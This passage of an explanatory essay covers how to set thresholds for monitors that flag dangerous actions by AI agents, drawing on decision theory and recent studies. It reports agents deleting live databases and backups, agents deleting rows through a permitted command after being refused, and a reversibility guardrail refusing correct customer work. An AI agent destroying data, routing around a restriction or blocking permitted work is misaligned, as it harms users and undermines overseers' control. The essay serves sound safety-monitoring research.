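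The statistician Abraham Wald's version is milder because it averages over the detector's errors, though it still assumes the least favorable state of the world. Suppose ten in a million actions are dangerous. The strict setting misses one of the ten, at an average cost of $50,000 per dangerous action, and the loose setting misses two, at $100,000. Flagging everything costs at most $10 per action. Under this rule, letting any action run is justified only if the detector misses fewer than one in 50,000 dangerous actions.

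The economist John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) is the classic criticism of such rules. Harsanyi was responding to the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that required a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires taking the bad job, however safe flying is and however good the other job. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street. Harsanyi concluded that it is irrational to let a very unlikely event determine a decision without regard to its probability.

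The objection applies fully to software agents, because almost anything they do could conceivably lead to a catastrophe. Reading a file could expose the agent to hidden instructions, and running a test could start a script that wipes a disk. A rule that considers only the worst possible outcome would block both actions.

Minimax might not even recommend blocking the commands. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong rule against creating risks is "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A blocked command could be a security patch that would have prevented a break-in. If the operator also considers the worst result of blocking, minimax may not clearly favor either choice.

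Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where maximizing expected utility would give nearly the same result. The detector calculations are consistent with this, since flagging everything also had the lowest expected loss for the $2 million actions considered earlier.

A worst-loss rule becomes usable when the worst case is limited to known examples. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of classifiers that screen text for harmful content, sets a "pessimistic" threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example and compares it with a balanced threshold, which maximizes the sum of the detection rate and the share of harmless examples passed. The pessimistic threshold catches every known case without necessarily blocking everything. However, a single mislabeled example could lower it substantially, and it doesn't guarantee catching kinds of harm that nobody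 has collected yet.

### A cap on one kind of error

The Neyman–Pearson approach caps one error rate and minimizes the other. It comes from the theory of hypothesis tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1928 and 1933. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) explains that researchers conventionally limit the chance of wrongly rejecting the default hypothesis to 5%, then look for a test with a small chance of the opposite error. An operator could instead cap the miss rate and choose the threshold that meets the cap with the fewest false alarms.

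If ten in a million actions are dangerous, the strict setting misses one of them (10%) and the loose setting misses two (20%). Only the strict setting meets a 10% cap on misses. Both meet a 20% cap, and the loose one raises fewer false alarms. If the operator instead caps false alarms at 1%, only the loose setting qualifies. The choice of setting therefore depends on the cap, and this approach provides no method for choosing the cap.

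An operator can cap the miss rate without estimating the loss from a miss. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare classes, notes that weighting errors by the loss they cause requires knowing those losses and doesn't guarantee that either error rate stays below a chosen level. The cap also keeps its meaning when the base rate changes, and a regulator can write it into a rule.

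Setting a cap is closer to minimizing expected loss than it looks, because the best rule under a cap also compares a likelihood ratio with a cut-off. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) states for classifiers. A cap therefore implies a ratio of costs, as a threshold does. Here, choosing the strict setting over the loose one makes sense only if a miss costs at least $810,000.

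When only one type of error is capped, the other can become very large. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows this on COMPAS, a dataset used for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. It adds an "undecided" outcome, much like the option to decline in Chow's rule, to control both errors among the cases the classifier decides. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) capped the share of unsafe outputs that its monitor missed and found high false-alarm rates at low caps. The false-alarm rate was higher for Claude, which produced more safe answers, than for Mistral.

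A cap on the miss rate also treats all misses alike. An operator who sets a single 10% cap accepts the same miss rate for scratch files and payroll records. Separate caps for different classes of action solve this, but to set them the operator has to judge how much worse one loss is than another.

### Losses that end the game

The most common reason for departing from the average is that some losses can't be recovered. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call these losses ruin. A gambler who has lost everything can't win it back in the next round, so a bet with a good average can still be a terrible one to repeat. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin over n exposures is

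**1 − (1 − p)^n**

A risk of one in 10,000 seems small once. After 10,000 exposures, the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 46,000 it is 99%.

Taleb and colleagues argue that ruin is permanent, so its harm is effectively infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh any real chance of it. They therefore reject cost-benefit analysis when ruin is possible.

The argument about repetition is sound as long as the risk per exposure doesn't fall over time. It is a reason to add up risk over the whole period, which an operator can do while still minimizing expected loss. The argument from infinite loss is much weaker. If any chance of ruin has infinite expected loss, the operator has no basis for preferring a one-in-a-trillion chance to a one-in-ten chance. Blocking the action doesn't solve this if blocking also carries some tiny chance of ruin.

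If ruin has a finite cost, an operator can keep the expected-loss rule and count bankruptcy as an additional cost. Suppose the operator runs a million actions a year at the costs in the example, and goes bankrupt if a year's losses exceed $3 million. The chance of bankruptcy is about 0.4% a year at the strict setting and 1.7% at the loose one. Over ten years, if the reserve is refilled each January, the chances rise to about 4% and 15%, respectively. The loose setting saves $310,000 in an average year, but the strict setting is better if bankruptcy would cost the owners more than about $24 million on top of the losses that caused it.

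Taleb and colleagues reserve their strict rule for harm that is both irreversible and widespread, such as human extinction, and accept cost-benefit analysis for limited, local harm. An agent that bankrupts one company would not usually meet that standard, though a fault that spread through many connected systems at once would come closer.

### Damage with no reliable average

Calculating expected loss requires the average damage per miss, which can be almost impossible to estimate. Taleb and colleagues contrast weight with wealth. No person weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. When damage is distributed like wealth, the largest event can do more damage than all the others combined, and an average calculated from records that don't yet include such an event is far too low.

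Suppose the chance that a miss does more than x dollars of damage is (10,000/x)^a, for any x above $10,000. The average damage is $60,000 if a is 1.2 and $210,000 if a is 1.05. The medians are about $18,000 and $19,000, so a few dozen incidents would not reliably distinguish the two cases, although the right threshold is about three and a half times lower when a is 1.05. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

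CVaR does not solve this problem, because whenever the overall average loss is infinite, the average of the worst 1% is infinite too. Even when damage is bounded, CVaR is harder to control than the average. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, adjust a system's settings as losses come in and prove that its CVaR approaches a chosen target. The amount by which CVaR can exceed the target shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations. For comparable methods that control expected loss, it shrinks faster, as one over the number of observations. They attribute the difference to the rarity of the events that determine CVaR.

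Limiting the damage is more effective than changing the measure. If the agent's credentials don't allow it to destroy more than $10 million, the two estimates of the average loss fall to $47,000 and $68,000, and the difference between them shrinks from a factor of 3.5 to less than 1.5.

### Harm to people who did not accept the risk

Suppose the operator pays for false alarms, but its customers bear the whole $500,000 when the detector misses. An operator who counted only its own costs would compare $0.85 per action at the strict setting with $0.04 at the loose one, and wrongly ignore the extra miss. The accounting should include everyone's losses. The totals of $1.35 for the strict setting and $1.04 for the loose one already do, and the loose setting still costs less.

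A harder question is whether losses imposed on others should get more weight than their size alone would give them. Taleb and colleagues treat risking everything one owns as a matter of personal preference, but hold that people who make decisions for a whole society have a duty to avoid catastrophe. Rawls went further and judged institutions by how well their worst-off members fare.

Harsanyi replied with the case of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. If the worse-off patient had absolute priority, the doctor would have to give the drug to the dying one, which Harsanyi thought plainly wrong.

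His example is effective against absolute priority, but not against giving some extra weight to harm that people did not agree to. A moderate weight would change the choice of setting here. If the operator counts each dollar a customer loses as more than $1.62 of its own losses, the strict setting has the lower weighted loss. Nobody can derive the right weight from a principle, and an operator could choose one after the fact to justify whichever setting is convenient.

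A cap on misses may be easier to defend here because the operator can publish it, and customers can decide whether to accept it before they give the agent access to their data. It also matters whether the operator can compensate customers for a miss. It may be able to refund lost money in full, but it can't make medical records private again once they are public.

### Floors and hard limits

An imagined disaster can also distort a threshold based on expected loss, if the disaster is large enough. Suppose someone claims that a command has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average damage is $1,000, a hundred times the cost of a false alarm, so the system should stop the command. If the chance is instead one in a trillion, the average damage is $1 and the command should run. No detector can tell these probabilities apart, so the decision depends on how large a disaster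 someone imagines.

The simplest reply is to set a plausibility floor, a probability below which the operator treats a harm as impossible. Taleb and colleagues do something similar when they treat some natural risks as practically zero because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But if the floor applies to each action separately, a million actions with risks just below it can add up to a substantial risk, so the operator also needs a limit on the total risk.

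Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose judging the plausibility of whole theories about the world instead. Their guardrail considers many theories, each with a probability given the evidence so far and its own prediction of harm. It multiplies the two numbers, finds the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's prediction. An invented case with three theories shows the effect:

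| Theory of what the command does | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes temporary files | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Deletes files another team may need | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| Deletes the only backup | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The weighted average chance of harm is 2.8%, and a pure worst-case rule would use 90%. The guardrail uses 20%, which is more cautious than the average. Under the guardrail, a theory with almost no support can't determine the decision just because it predicts a high chance of harm.

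Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the selected theory's estimate of harm will be at least as high as the true one. The proof requires the true theory to be among those considered from the start, and it doesn't establish how many observations are enough. A guardrail for a real agent would also need some way to generate the theories and learn which outcomes count as harm, and the researchers leave that problem to future work.

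Hard limits avoid most of this estimation. The operator applies the fixed approval rule described earlier to a few listed classes of action, such as deleting backups or transferring large sums, and the expected-loss rule to everything else. Taleb and colleagues similarly separate ruin from ordinary risk, though they reserve strict treatment for much more severe harms.

A list of forbidden actions can be incomplete, since an agent forbidden to delete a database might still be able to overwrite every table in it. Deciding what belongs on the list also requires at least a rough judgment of damage and probability. Where that judgment is right, a hard limit often gives the same result as minimizing expected loss. A hard limit has the further advantage of still applying when an attacker has written a persuasive explanation of why a particular deletion is safe.

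## Can the damage and the miss rate be measured well enough?

A hard limit needs only a rough judgment of damage. The expected-loss rule needs a damage estimate for each action, and a cap on misses needs a measured miss rate. The damage estimate doesn't have to be exact, since the best policy in the earlier net-benefit example stayed the same over wide ranges of damage.

### What goes into a damage score

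Five facts about an action matter most: whether anyone can reverse it, how many things it affects, who owns them, whether it runs on a live system or a test one, and how sensitive the data is. Suppose an agent proposes to delete 40 branches that each hold $500 of work, and there is a 10% chance that nobody has another copy. The average damage is 40 × $500 × 10%, or $2,000. On a disposable test server the branches are worth nothing, so the damage is zero. Ownership affects the probability of a mistake more than the damage from one. For example, an agent that deletes a file it created an hour ago is probably allowed to.

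Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes, from lowest to highest: those that have no effect; those the agent can undo exactly; those it can make up for at a known, limited cost; those that take another person or an open-ended effort to repair; and those that nothing can repair. An action counts as exactly undoable only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, for example, restoring a backup doesn't undo the disclosure.

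Restoring a file from a backup can do harm even when the backup is good. In tests, it removed the agent's edit, but it also erased a colleague's later work in all eight cases where there was any.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, measure how far an action reaches. Their system repairs faults in an application built from many small connected services. It tries each proposed repair in a simulation and adds up the effects on every service within three links of the target:

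**blast radius = sum of (traffic weight of the service × share of simulated time it is degraded)**

The system then combines this with r, a fixed reversibility score for each type of action, which runs from 0.10 for restarting a service to 0.90 for rolling back a configuration:

**confidence = 1 − (blast radius / largest blast radius among the proposed repairs) × (1 − r)**

A repair runs without review if its confidence is at least 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to under 2% but increased the share of repairs sent to a person from 5% to 80%.

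The second formula discards much of what the first one measures. The ratio can't exceed one, so the confidence can't fall below r, and a configuration rollback always runs, no matter how many services it would degrade. Dividing by the largest proposed repair also removes the absolute size of the damage, which the threshold rule needs.

### A score for the tool or for the call

The easiest way to score damage is to give each tool a fixed number. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assign 6,108 tools a risk level from 1 to 5 based on their names and descriptions. A researcher who had not seen these labels then rated 150 of the tools. The researcher's ratings matched the labels exactly for 60% of the tools and were within one level for 77%. If each level stood for ten times the damage of the one below, the two damage estimates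 for each of the other 23% would differ by a factor of at least 100.

Li and colleagues use the levels to decide which tools to offer an agent before it makes any calls, and they state that the levels don't account for arguments or environment. A threshold for individual actions has to account for both, because the same database tool may read a row or delete a table.

Tool developers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. For 118 of 481 tools, these labels implied a different class from the one in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, and for 61 tools the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask permission. The registry isn't a reliable standard either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the registry's labels with AI assistance, the new ratings matched 75 and were higher for 67.

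Their classifier therefore also reads the arguments of each call. For instance, it treats a preview of a file edit as harmless, but not the edit itself. It puts calls it doesn't recognize in the irreversible class. They warn against simple keyword rules because a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can still run a function that changes data. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) connects such labels to a threshold. That system requires more confidence to run a small model's proposed action if the action would change or destroy something.

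A command's arguments are still not enough to judge the damage when it depends on the state of the system. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models maintenance tasks on nine kinds of database. In one of them, Valkey, the command FLUSHDB empties the numbered database the connection is using. Every connection starts in database 0, which held the live data, while the test data was in database 1. In 23 trials, an agent that was supposed to clear the test data ran FLUSHDB without switching databases first and emptied the live data. The command's text is the same in either database, so a judge given only the command, like one of the baselines in *CARE* (2026), a study of checkers for shell commands, can't distinguish clearing the test data from deleting the live data.

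The same study shows how much recovery matters. With default settings, agents destroyed protected rows in 14% of trials on Cassandra and 15% on MySQL. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and after a recovery attempt none of its 432 trials had permanent loss. On MySQL the rate was still 15%, though Kaya and colleagues, who make a database tool, point out that their setup had purged the log that might have allowed some recovery. Across all nine databases, 392 trials had permanent loss, and in 215 of them the agent had lost only a backup copy. How much harm that does depends on whether the original later fails, which nobody knows when the agent acts.

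Whether lost data can be recovered sometimes depends on things outside the operator's systems. Kaya and colleagues report that in February 2026 a coding agent at DataTalks.Club deleted a production database and its automatic snapshots, and the data came back a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held. A damage score computed beforehand would have treated the loss as permanent.

When an agent proposes a call, a system can also look for a way to undo it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that uses a hand-written list of tool relationships and the current state to search for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed one. The least reversible step sets the score, and the guardrail refuses anything below 0.80. Average task reward rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and customer-service domain. In the retail domain, the strongest model's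 reward fell from 0.38 to 0.17. A customer may well want an irreversible purchase, so a guardrail that scores only reversibility and ignores the probability of a mistake refuses much correct work.

### How well models judge damage

If a table of tools is too coarse, a language model could read each action and estimate its damage. Models are fairly good at ranking described harms by severity. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other physical agents, used two models to rate the severity of hazards from 1 to 10. People agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 pairs. The hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, so some comparisons were easy. A correct order also doesn't show whether one hazard is twice or a thousand times as bad as another.

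In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) asked three frontier models to grade what agents had done in simulated office tasks, using a seven-level severity scale based on whether an action was reversible, reached other people or expanded someone's access. The models matched labels from a rule-based program in 86% to 97% of 188 cases, and when they erred, they tended to overrate severity. But half of those cases had no harmful effect, and the program takes reversibility from a fixed table of tools. The agreement shows that models can apply a written scale to a finished record, but a detector has to judge an action before it happens, on a system it may know little about.

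The best evidence on live systems comes from a vendor. Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, a September 2026 evaluation by the company Sola Security, compared its own product with two coding agents on 28 questions about a real Amazon cloud environment. The product has a map of the environment prepared in advance, while the agents had to explore through read-only commands. Judge models split the answers into separate claims, pooled them, weighted them by importance, and measured the share of the pool that each system's supported claims covered. Four of the questions concerned blast radius:

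| Question | Sola's product | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank my resources by blast radius | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Which identities give the widest reach if compromised? | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| How far does my most exposed resource reach if compromised? | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Walk me through my riskiest cluster | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

These figures are not accuracy rates, because a fact that all three systems missed doesn't count against any of them. The product's lead is also much smaller on the third question, which is the closest to what a detector has to decide about a single action. No system covered half of the pool on that question.

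The coding agents' errors are worrying because they make the damage look smaller than it is. On another question, Claude Code sampled 40 of about 5,000 storage buckets and reported that none had access policies. 65 buckets had a policy granting read access to everyone, though other settings may have blocked some of that access. An incomplete search like this underestimates the blast radius, so the threshold is set too high. An operator can reduce this error by treating the result as unknown when a search finds nothing, unless the search covered everything.

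### Damage that builds up over several steps

An agent may read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to someone outside the company. Each step can look harmless, but together they leak data. The models in Owiredu-Ashley's study had trouble with such sequences and gave every chain of escalating actions the score of its worst single step.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, March 2026) tries to predict these violations. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be reversed. Twelve rules convert these into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. A run reaches the violated level when the agent has accessed sensitive data or credentials, used the network, and done something irreversible.

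The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, which produced 357 runs. They used 285 of these to estimate, separately for four categories of task, how often an agent moves from each level to every other. The estimates for each category form a Markov chain, a model in which the next level depends only on the current one. Applying the table of transition probabilities five times gives the chance of a violation within five steps. For an agent at the mild level, that chance was 85% in research and communication tasks and below 5% in system administration and debugging. The monitor flags a run when the chance exceeds a threshold for the run's task category.

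On the remaining 72 runs, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flagged four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). It raised the alarm 3.7 steps ahead on average. A language model that judged each step alone caught 53% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe runs. With so few runs, the monitor's 95% intervals are wide, at 83% to 99% for detection and 5% to 27% for false alarms.

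Knowing each run's category may explain the monitor's whole result. Across the 357 runs, every communication run and 80% of data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of runs in the other categories. The researchers kept this mix in the test set, so a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before its first step would catch about 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flag about four of the 34 safe runs, matching the monitor's result.

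The labels are also coarse. An email sent after the agent has read sensitive data counts as a violation even if the agent removed that data from the message. More than half of the test runs were violations. If only one run in 1,000 were a violation, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

Simpler forms of memory may help too. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard classifies any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks they could trace to a particular action. The guard would have stopped all 29 at that action, while a rule that asks before every write would have stopped 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have caused only nine more interruptions than that rule. However, all 11 extra catches came from treating web visits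 as a possible data leak, and both rules interrupted harmless runs about 1.6 times each.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) instead gives each resource a blast-radius score between 0 and 1 and deducts it from a running budget before each action. This limits the total damage from many small steps. But adding scores doesn't account for the harm in the email example, where reading the file and sending a message would each have a low score but are harmful together.

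### How many dangerous cases a test needs

An operator needs examples of dangerous actions to measure misses, and these are scarce. Anthropic's two-stage checker missed nine of only 52 cases, so its 17% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a false alarm costs $2, and the checker flags 0.4% of harmless actions. If the checker misses 17% of dangerous actions, blocking all actions becomes cheaper than running the ones it passes once a miss costs about $115,000. Across the whole interval for the miss rate, this break-even cost ranges from $67,000 to $212,000. An operator who can estimate damage only to the nearest power of ten gains little from a more precise miss rate.

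Showing that a miss rate is very low takes far more data. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)^n. To rule out a miss rate of m or higher with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough cases to bring this below 5%:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
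| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A detector that meets the limit can still fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit in the last row, has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without a miss.

These numbers assume the cases are independent. Kaya and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.9% for permanent loss on Cassandra, based on zero losses in 432 trials. But the trials repeat a dozen tasks with different wordings, models and random seeds, and Kaya and colleagues note that each database has only about a dozen independent units. With 12 cases instead of 432, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 24%. Small test sets also make differences between systems look more precise than they are. On Younesi's test, which also has 52 tasks, risky wrong actions fell from 15.4% to 3.8%, or from eight to two.

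An operator also can't easily collect misses from real use, because people usually review the actions a detector flags, and misses are among the ones it passed. The invented detector let through one dangerous action in 99,000, so a reviewer checking passed actions at random would have to read about 99,000 to find one miss.

### Invented cases as a substitute

Developers can write or generate thousands of dangerous actions in a day, but the miss rate measured on them covers only the kinds of danger the developers thought of. Suppose those kinds make up 95% of real dangers and the detector misses 0.1% of them, but it misses half of the other 5%, which nobody imagined. The true miss rate is then 2.6%, and testing more cases from the same generator would not reveal it.

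The problem gets worse when the same people write the test and the defense. Kaya and colleagues tested a list of forbidden command patterns on scripted database mistakes, and it stopped every mass update. They discount this result because they had written the patterns and the mistakes in the same week. The list also failed against a set of commands designed to evade it.

Invented cases are still useful for finding weaknesses. A miss on a realistic one is a real fault that the developers can fix, and rare, severe actions may appear only in invented cases. But invented cases don't show how much weight each kind of danger has in practice. An operator can estimate those weights from a smaller set of real incidents, then use them to average the miss rates for the different kinds.

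### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An operator with a set of labeled cases can use conformal risk control to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on future cases below a target on average. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, published in July 2026, applies this method to monitors that watch a model's output as it appears.

To cap misses, the operator collects n dangerous cases and counts how many the detector would miss at each possible threshold. The operator then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

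**(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε**

where ε is the cap. The highest acceptable threshold raises the fewest false alarms. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen case as if it were a miss. With 52 cases and a cap of 10%, a threshold with four misses is acceptable, because 5/53 is 9.4%. With a cap of 1%, even a threshold with no misses fails, because 1/53 is 1.9%, and the operator would have to flag everything. A cap of 0.1% takes at least 999 cases.

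That is only a third of the 2,995 in the table above, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of cases an operator might have collected. Suppose many operators each gathered 999 dangerous cases and set the threshold at the lowest score among them. Their average miss rate would be 0.1%, but about 37% of the operators would have a higher rate, and none would know whether theirs was higher.

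*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* also describes a stricter version that replaces the left side of the rule with an upper confidence limit on the miss rate. At 95% confidence, no more than 5% of operators would exceed the cap. This version requires a lower threshold and more cases, again about 3,000 for a cap of 0.1%. The paper recommends it where a single violation would be very damaging and there is enough data.

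The experiment with capped misses, mentioned earlier for its high false-alarm rates, used wrong answers to mathematics problems in place of unsafe outputs. Both versions kept misses within the cap. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and the Mistral model 26%. That gap alone doesn't explain why Claude had more false alarms, because the false-alarm rate is measured only on correct answers. Claude may have made too few mistakes to calibrate on, which makes the correction larger, or its mistakes may have been harder to distinguish from correct work.

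### What severity adds to the sample size

The rule above counts every miss equally. To limit damage instead, the operator can assign each missed action a loss equal to its damage, and each caught action a loss of zero. Suppose no loss can exceed B. Dividing the losses and the target by B puts everything on the scale from 0 to 1 that the method requires. Multiplying by B again gives

**(total missed damage + B) / (n + 1) ≤ ε**

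where ε is now the acceptable average loss per dangerous action. The missed damage can't be negative, so the correction B/(n + 1) must itself be no larger than ε. This gives a minimum number of cases:

**n ≥ B/ε − 1**

If the target is $2,000 and no miss can cost more than $20,000, nine cases could be enough. A worst loss of $2 million raises the minimum to 999, and $20 million raises it to 9,999. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold must catch every damaging action in the calibration set. With 1,999 cases and a worst loss of $2 million, it could miss one action that causes the full $2 million.

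The data requirement therefore grows in proportion to the worst possible loss, but the most damaging actions usually have the fewest examples. Setting a separate threshold for each level of damage doesn't avoid this, because it divides the cases into smaller groups. In a group where every miss costs $2 million, a target of $2,000 is equivalent to a 0.1% cap on misses and requires at least 999 cases from that group alone. An operator who can't collect that many could limit the agent's permissions so that no action can cause more than $200,000 in damage, which lowers the minimum to 99.

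The formula also requires a correct B and correct damage labels. If a case labeled $2,000 could really have cost $2 million, the guarantee doesn't hold.

Both versions of the method assume that calibration cases and future cases come from the same pool in random order. An attacker who searches for commands that the detector misses breaks this assumption. An ordinary agent can break it too, because blocking one action changes what it tries next. When Kaya and colleagues withdrew permission to empty or drop tables, agents that were refused then deleted rows from the same table with a permitted command in six of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and eight of 36 on MySQL. Calibration cases collected before the restriction would have contained few such deletions. An operator who changes the model, its tools or the detector therefore needs new dangerous cases before relying on the old threshold.

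## Should costs enter the training, the prompt or the final rule?

An operator who has estimated the damage from a miss can use the estimate at three points. Developers can train the detector with more weight on examples where an error would do more damage. If the detector is a language model, the operator can state the costs in its prompt and ask it to weigh them when it decides. Or the operator can ask the detector only for a probability and have a few lines of code compare it with the threshold C_FA / (C_FA + C_M). In theory all three can lead to the same decisions, but in tests they often don't, and stating the costs in the prompt has worked worst.

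### Weights on the training examples

Ordinary training treats an error on one example as seriously as an error on any other. If developers instead count each dangerous example C_M times and each harmless one C_FA times, a well-fitted model no longer outputs the probability of danger, p. It outputs

**q = p × C_M / (p × C_M + (1 − p) × C_FA)**

*Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) gives an equivalent formula. After training on weighted examples, the new score reaches 0.5 exactly when p, the probability that an action is dangerous, reaches the usual threshold. If a false alarm costs $2 and a miss costs $2,000, an action with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous gets a score of 0.5. With enough data and a flexible enough model, weighting the examples therefore has the same effect as lowering the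 threshold.

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) compared several ways of using costs on a simulated wheeled robot. In 2,000 runs, the robot tried to cross a 20-by-20-metre arena with eight obstacles. Every few tenths of a second, a detector used the last second of motion and sensor data to predict whether something would go wrong in the next five seconds. Ferzana set the cost of straying from the route at 1, a near-miss at 5 and a collision at 25. One method gave each example a fixed weight of 1 plus twice its cost, so failing to predict a near-miss counted 11 times as much as a false alarm.

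An adaptive version raised the weights further when the robot was moving fast, was close to an obstacle or had noisy sensor readings. The weight of a near-miss then ranged from 8.5 in the calmest conditions to 121 in the worst. The table gives the results for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. Its last column gives the estimated number of extra false alarms each step causes per unit of missed cost it avoids, assuming the false-alarm rates hold for all the simulated data.

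| Method | Missed cost | False-alarm rate | Extra false alarms per unit saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training, no costs | 1,940 | 14% | |
| Lower threshold on a standard model | 1,044 | 24% | 6 |
| Fixed cost weights | 313 | 33% | 7 |
| Weights that vary with conditions | 160 | 40% | 25 |
| Fully adaptive weights | 82 | 50% | 66 |

Missed cost falls by 96% from the first row to the last, but each further reduction requires more false alarms. The final step is worthwhile only if a false alarm does less than 1/66 as much harm as failing to predict that the robot will stray from its route.

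To test whether adaptive weights also made the detector better at telling danger from safety, Ferzana adjusted the thresholds until the fixed and adaptive versions both flagged about 33% of harmless cases. Missed costs were then 318 with fixed weights and 306 with adaptive weights. Ferzana concludes, and these figures support, that almost all of the earlier fall from 313 to 82 came from flagging more cases, which an operator could have done by lowering the threshold on the fixed version. There is no such comparison between fixed weights and the standard model with a lower threshold, so the published figures don't show whether fixed weights made the detector better at telling danger from safety.

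Changing the type of model improved detection. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had a missed cost of 24 without any cost weights. Its published precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%. Its missed cost was lower than that of the most cautious logistic regression, and it raised about one thirty-fifth as many false alarms. Adding cost weights to XGBoost lowered its missed cost to 7.

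No robot collided with anything in the main simulation, so it couldn't show how well the detectors catch the most serious failures. Ferzana ran another 600 episodes with a less careful robot, and 108 ended in a collision. Class-balanced training caught 85% of the collision cases with a false-alarm rate of 24%. Fixed weights caught 97% with a false-alarm rate of 41%, and adaptive weights caught 98% with a rate of 80%. A detector that flags 80% of harmless moments is close to a rule that blocks everything. Ferzana considers adaptive weights defensible only where a collision would be catastrophic, and recommends fixed weights for most uses.

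### When a threshold is not enough

The equivalence between weights and thresholds fails for models too simple to represent the true probability. Finocchiaro and colleagues show this with an example that has two features, x₁ and x₂. A positive x₁ suggests the costly class, but the strength of that evidence depends on the ratio x₁/x₂. If a model can only separate the classes with a straight line, the best line is x₁ = 0 when both errors cost the same. When a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, the best line is x₁ = −0.8 × x₂, which has a different slope.

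A model trained without costs learns a decision line whose slope suits equal costs. Changing the threshold shifts the line but doesn't change its slope, so no threshold gives the best decisions when costs are unequal. Training with the costs lets the model learn the right slope.

In experiments with 500 examples per dataset, this made a modest difference. On the German loan data that Elkan criticized, ordinary training had an average cost of 0.80 per case. Searching for a better threshold reduced it to 0.69, about two-thirds of the improvement from training with the costs, which reduced it to 0.63. Finocchiaro and colleagues say they are not arguing for cost-based training in general, because a model trained for one set of costs is less useful to people with different ones. A detector built on a large language model should have less of this problem than a small classifier trained on a few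 hundred incidents.

Training can sometimes improve the detector even when developers don't know the exact costs. In *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) trained deep neural networks with objectives called Beta losses. These networks had lower error costs, higher accuracy and a larger area under the ROC curve than networks trained with standard objectives. The larger area means they ranked cases better, which moving a threshold can't achieve.

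### Evidence from fraud detection

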